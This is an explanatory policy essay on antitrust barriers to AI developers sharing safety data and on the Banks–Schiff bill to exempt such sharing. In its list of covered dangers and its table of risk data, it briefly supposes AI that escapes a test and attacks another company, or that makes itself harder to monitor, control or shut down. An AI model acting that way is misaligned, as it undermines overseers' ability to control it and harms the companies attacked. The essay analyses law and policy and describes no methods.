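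On 7 October, after both statements were made, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. They wanted it for a coordinated slowdown, so the request is little evidence of whether antitrust law prevents them from exchanging jailbreaks. The subscribers' class action cites Lehane's remark, so a lawyer who approved such talks in August might not approve them now.

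### Other reasons for keeping quiet

An antitrust exemption wouldn't remove developers' other reasons not to share. They want to keep their best work secret, and some of their leaders dislike each other. Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalry may also limit cooperation. Antitrust law alone can't explain why SpaceXAI doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, because six of its rivals joined under the same law.

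Developers may also worry about other kinds of lawsuit. An injured person's lawyer would want an incident report because it shows what the company knew about a danger and when. If the company shares the report with rivals, the lawyer can also look for it in their files. The FTC has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies that will probably require documents and executives' testimony, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company under investigation has reason to be careful about what it writes down, even if antitrust law allows it to share the information.

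These causes are hard to separate, even by comparing data that the 2015 cybersecurity act already protects with data that it doesn't. The Forum's members share vulnerabilities and jailbreaks, many of which the act probably covers, but there is no public sign that they routinely share scores for unreleased models. This pattern fits the theory that antitrust is the obstacle, but it fits the secrecy theory equally well, because those scores are also what a developer would least like a rival to see.

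Antitrust law probably deters some sharing, mostly of kinds that lawyers haven't dealt with before. The evidence doesn't show that it is the main obstacle, or that developers would share much more without it.

### Kanter and Khan: the law already allows it

Jonathan Kanter and Lina Khan, who led DOJ's Antitrust Division and the FTC under President Biden, both oppose an exemption. As quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Kanter argues that legitimate cooperation on safety doesn't need one "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Khan says existing law already deals with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products", which in her view gives each developer a legal reason to make its own models safe.

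They argue that if useful sharing is lawful, an exemption changes the result only in cases the plaintiff would have won, where the sharing did more harm than good to competition. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller points to several existing routes with different degrees of protection.

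A lawsuit is expensive even for a defendant that wins, which weakens the argument. Developer A pays for its own defence, while much of the benefit of sharing a jailbreak goes to its rivals' customers and to people who use no AI, such as patients at the two clinics in the earlier example. A could be 95% sure of winning and still decide not to share. An exemption that ended weak cases early could change that decision without protecting conduct that courts would condemn.

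This reassurance is also awkward coming from Kanter and Khan, because their agencies withdrew the guidance that a lawyer would have cited to defend an exchange. Neither is in office now, so a company can't learn from their opinions what today's enforcers will do.

### Ferguson and Gomez: beware of the incumbents

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson distrusts the companies' motives. He said at Georgetown University on 15 September that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off", though he called this his personal opinion. The Indian Express reports that he accused them of seeking barriers to entry to keep out challengers. He didn't name Anthropic, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a waiver a few days before.

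Regulation and an antitrust exemption could reinforce each other in favoring large developers. If a new law required a $5 million safety audit, the audit would cost a developer with $10 billion in revenue 0.05% of that revenue, but it would cost a startup with $20 million in revenue 25%. If the exemption also let the largest developers design the audit together, they would have some control over how much their challengers had to spend.

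Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar objection, writing that the rules for such an important technology can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so it would suffer if they used a waiver to shut out rivals, but it would also gain if they got no waiver and had to compete harder. According to PYMNTS, some lawmakers and other smaller technology companies also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

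This objection is strongest against joint standards and joint delays. It is much weaker against an exchange of attack methods that any reasonably secure developer can join, because a startup that learns to block an attack can compete better. Ferguson's complaint also fits some companies better than others. OpenAI supports several bills on AI risk but said it didn't need a waiver, so it was not obviously asking for both legislation and a waiver.

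Ferguson also does not oppose guidance in general, as his criticism of the 2024 withdrawal showed. He has since become a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, so his views may influence more than the FTC's own cases.

### Woodward: update the cybersecurity statement

Woodward said in September that the administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover threats from AI. An update could be fairly short. The agencies might say, for example, that they treat warnings about jailbreaks, stolen model weights and escaped AI agents like warnings about computer viruses, and that companies should leave prices and launch dates out of what they share.

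When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust specialists in November about AI developers that coordinate on safety, the most common answer was that developers need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. One panelist wanted "prompt (!)" replies to requests for business review letters. Another, who also favoured a letter, wrote: "I only wish I had more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better." The panelist who objected to weighing safety against competition also supported guidance, because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a statute.

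The flexibility of guidance is less attractive to the companies. The agencies withdrew two sets of guidance in under two years, and a developer can't base a lasting exchange on a statement that they may withdraw after the next election. The 2014 statement didn't settle the matter for cybersecurity either, since Congress passed an exemption 20 months later.

No update seems to have appeared by early December. The administration had also promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, and guidance would be an obvious way to do so. Woodward had told developers to come to him. Koenig's October report suggests that some did approach regulators but asked for much more than an updated cybersecurity statement could provide.

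### New safe harbors in the collaboration guidelines

The agencies could address AI in the general guidelines they began considering in February. Several organisations asked them to, according to Just Security, including RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and the Council on Strategic Risks, which studies security threats. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute and Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center also asked for guidance on AI security. All three institutions generally favour lighter regulation, so they would probably welcome clearer limits on enforcement in any industry. The Law Reform Institute, which helped with the bill, also commented.

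Security researchers and free-market groups want much the same thing, which is encouraging, but they could still disagree about what a safe harbor should look like. The International Center for Law & Economics, which tends to be sceptical of antitrust enforcement, still wants zones based on market share. That old model would be nearly useless here. In the earlier example of a narrow market with five developers, only one of the ten possible pairs, the two smallest with 20% between them, would fit inside the old 20% zone. The 25% limit that the Center proposes for research wouldn't let in any other pair.

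A safe harbor for risk data would be more useful if it depended on what companies share and who sees it. The agencies could say that they won't normally challenge an exchange of methods for attacking released models if only safety staff receive them and any developer with adequate security can join, which are conditions a lawyer could check in an afternoon.

The usual argument against safe harbors is that companies design harmful arrangements to fit them. The Agri Stats reports were anonymous, for example, but some processors worked out who had supplied the data. That is a good reason to exclude statistics about prices and output from a safe harbor. It is less of a worry for a description of how criminals tricked a chatbot, because the description reveals little about the company that shared it.

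### The case for a statute

Only Congress can stop private plaintiffs from suing. Felstead suggests two ways to do it. Congress could extend the research act to cover limits on output that demonstrably reduce risk, through a process that is public, temporary and open to review. Or it could pass an exemption like the one for cybersecurity.

Just Security gives an example of an agreement that current law would probably prevent. An executive order asks developers to let the government examine new frontier models for 30 days before release, and officials had reportedly considered 90. If developer A waits 90 days and developer B waits 30, B gets two extra months to win customers, so A has a reason to stop at 30. They could both promise to wait 90 days, but that would be an agreement to delay products, and a customer could sue over it even if new guidance allowed it.

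Few members of the Chamber's panel wanted a statute. They worried that technology would soon make the rules obsolete, or that politics would shape the text. Those worries are reasonable for AI, where a definition can go out of date within a year. A time limit on the exemption would help, because Congress would have to review it before renewing it. But if Congress renewed it repeatedly for short periods, as it has the 2015 act, developers might not know a month ahead whether they would still be protected.

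### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have written an exemption specifically for AI. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), as they called their bill in the U.S. Congress, covers six dangers:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
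3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health.
4. AI makes it much harder for people to monitor, control or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the first four dangers.
6. AI is open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of one of the first five, or that benefits one of the four countries.

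The senators mostly promote the bill as a defence against model copying. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) puts Chinese espionage in its headline. A one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look suspicious for a busy customer. Comparing accounts across companies could reveal a pattern that one company would miss.

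The bill goes well beyond copying, however. It would let two or more companies exchange information or assistance about any of the six dangers and agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI. Before a joint delay, they would have to send DOJ a written notice identifying the danger and the scope of the restriction. They would not need DOJ's approval or have to wait for a reply, and the bill sets no maximum length for the delay. The two developers in the 90-day example could therefore make their promise if they met the bill's other conditions.

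### Which risk data the bill would cover

The bill's exemption depends on the danger and would apply to AI in development as well as released products, so it would cover much of the data that the 2015 act leaves out. The examples below apply the bill's definitions, which no court has interpreted.

| Kind of risk data | Probably covered | Probably left out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | A score for how well an unreleased model helps with biological weapons | Scores for invented answers, flattery or needless refusals |
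| Incident data | AI agents escape a test and attack another company; Chinese labs copy a model | A chatbot gives a user a recipe for an illegal drug; a European startup copies a model for commercial reasons |
| Risk estimates | A forecast that a model due in the spring could help someone shut down a power grid | A forecast that the next model will still invent legal citations |

The data the bill leaves out is mostly about ordinary product quality, where developers compete hardest for customers, so the exclusion is sensible. The bill may also not cover an incident in which an agent leaks one customer's files to an ordinary thief, but developers could share information about it under the 2015 act while that act remains in force.

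The bill restricts the sharing of business plans less than the 2015 act does. Its exemption for sharing information excludes price fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. Unlike the 2015 act, it doesn't exclude exchanges of customer lists or information about future competitive planning. A developer could therefore argue that the bill protects a warning that includes a launch date. The developer would still have to show that it disclosed the date to reduce one of the six dangers, which would be difficult if the warning was just as useful without the date.

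None of those exclusions applies to agreements to delay or limit AI. Developers that jointly refused to sell a dangerous model to some customers might claim that exemption, although a court would ordinarily treat the refusal as a possible boycott.

### What a developer would have to prove

A developer that relied on the bill would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered danger. Under the bill, a purpose is exclusive if "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action had another aim.

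Companies may find this hardest to prove for model copying, the problem the senators emphasise. If three developers closed a customer's account, the customer could argue that they did it to protect their revenue, and one email about lost sales might be enough to send the question to a jury.

The test also conflicts with the advice to mention benefits to customers in an exchange's founding documents. Mentioning them helps under the rule of reason, but under the bill a plaintiff could quote those statements as proof of a second purpose. Lawyers could reduce the problem by carefully wording the documents to present better products as a result of reducing the danger.

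Because the developer has to prove its purpose, it could seldom get a lawsuit dismissed at the start and would usually have to hand over documents first. The 2015 act, by contrast, requires courts to promptly dismiss suits over protected sharing. The bill would therefore reduce litigation costs less than it might seem to, and reducing those costs is one of the better reasons for having an exemption.

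A company that receives data must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. If company A warns company B about a jailbreak and B's sales team uses the warning to set prices, B loses its exemption. A would apparently keep its exemption as long as it acted in good faith.

DOJ could ask a court to stop conduct that qualified for the exemption, but it would have to show that the conduct was reasonably likely to increase the covered dangers overall. This could matter a great deal for a slowdown because, if Meserole's estimate of the US lead is right, DOJ could argue that a six-month pause would let Chinese developers catch up and leave the world less safe.

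The notices to DOJ would be secret and exempt from release under freedom of information law. Secrecy makes sense when a notice describes a dangerous flaw, but customers might not know why several products were late, and smaller rivals would have no chance to object. The bill would be easier to defend if DOJ had to publish at least the names of the participants and the length of each delay.

### Whom each proposal would bind

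| Proposal | DOJ and the FTC | State attorneys general | Private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Can sue | Can sue | Can sue |
| Updated cybersecurity statement | Promise restraint, but can change their minds | Can sue | Can sue, though a judge may find the statement persuasive |
| Safe harbor in new guidelines | Promise restraint under stated conditions, but can change their minds | Can sue | Can sue, though a judge may find the guidelines persuasive |
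| Research act extended to cover some delays, as Felstead suggests | Can sue, but would probably have to meet the rule of reason | Same, and could recover only single damages if the developers had notified the agencies | Same as for the states |
| Banks–Schiff bill | Lose if the developer proves its defence, except that DOJ can still stop conduct that increases the dangers | Lose on federal claims, and on claims under state antitrust laws consistent with federal law, if the developer proves its defence | Lose if the developer proves its defence |

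The bill uses the 2015 act's definition of antitrust law, so it covers some state laws. It might not cover a claim under a state's general unfair competition law, and it wouldn't protect a developer if an injured person sued over the incident itself.

Updated guidance seems the best first step for getting developers to share attack methods. The agencies could issue it without Congress, and such sharing is already fairly safe under existing law. Guidance would do much less to protect sharing scores from unreleased models, because a customer with a plausible claim could sue despite it, so an exemption has a real advantage there. The protection for joint delays is the hardest part of the Banks–Schiff bill to justify, at least while the notices stay secret and the delays have no time limit. Congress could pass the information-sharing half of the bill without that protection.

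### Where the bill stands

Schiff and Banks first tried to attach their proposal to the annual defence bill. They filed an amendment on 13 July, according to the Congressional Record (2026), and the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table". This meant the Senate could still vote on the amendment later, but it was not yet part of the bill. On 23 July they introduced the proposal as a separate bill, S. 5105. U.S. Congress records list nine sponsors from both parties for the House version, H.R. 9914, which went to the Judiciary Committee.

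In mid-September NDTV Profit carried a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that the proposal had become part of the defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, which leaves open whether it was still there by September. Neither report establishes that Congress will vote on the exemption.

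Congress was still negotiating the final defence bill at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push, backed by the leaders of both parties in the House, to add limits on chip sales to China. Lawmakers were therefore still willing to attach technology measures to the bill, but it was unclear whether the antitrust exemption was among them.

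If Congress doesn't pass the exemption before the new session begins in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in that session. Two of the House sponsors, George Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, co-chair a new AI safety caucus, whose more than two dozen members plan to help write AI bills.
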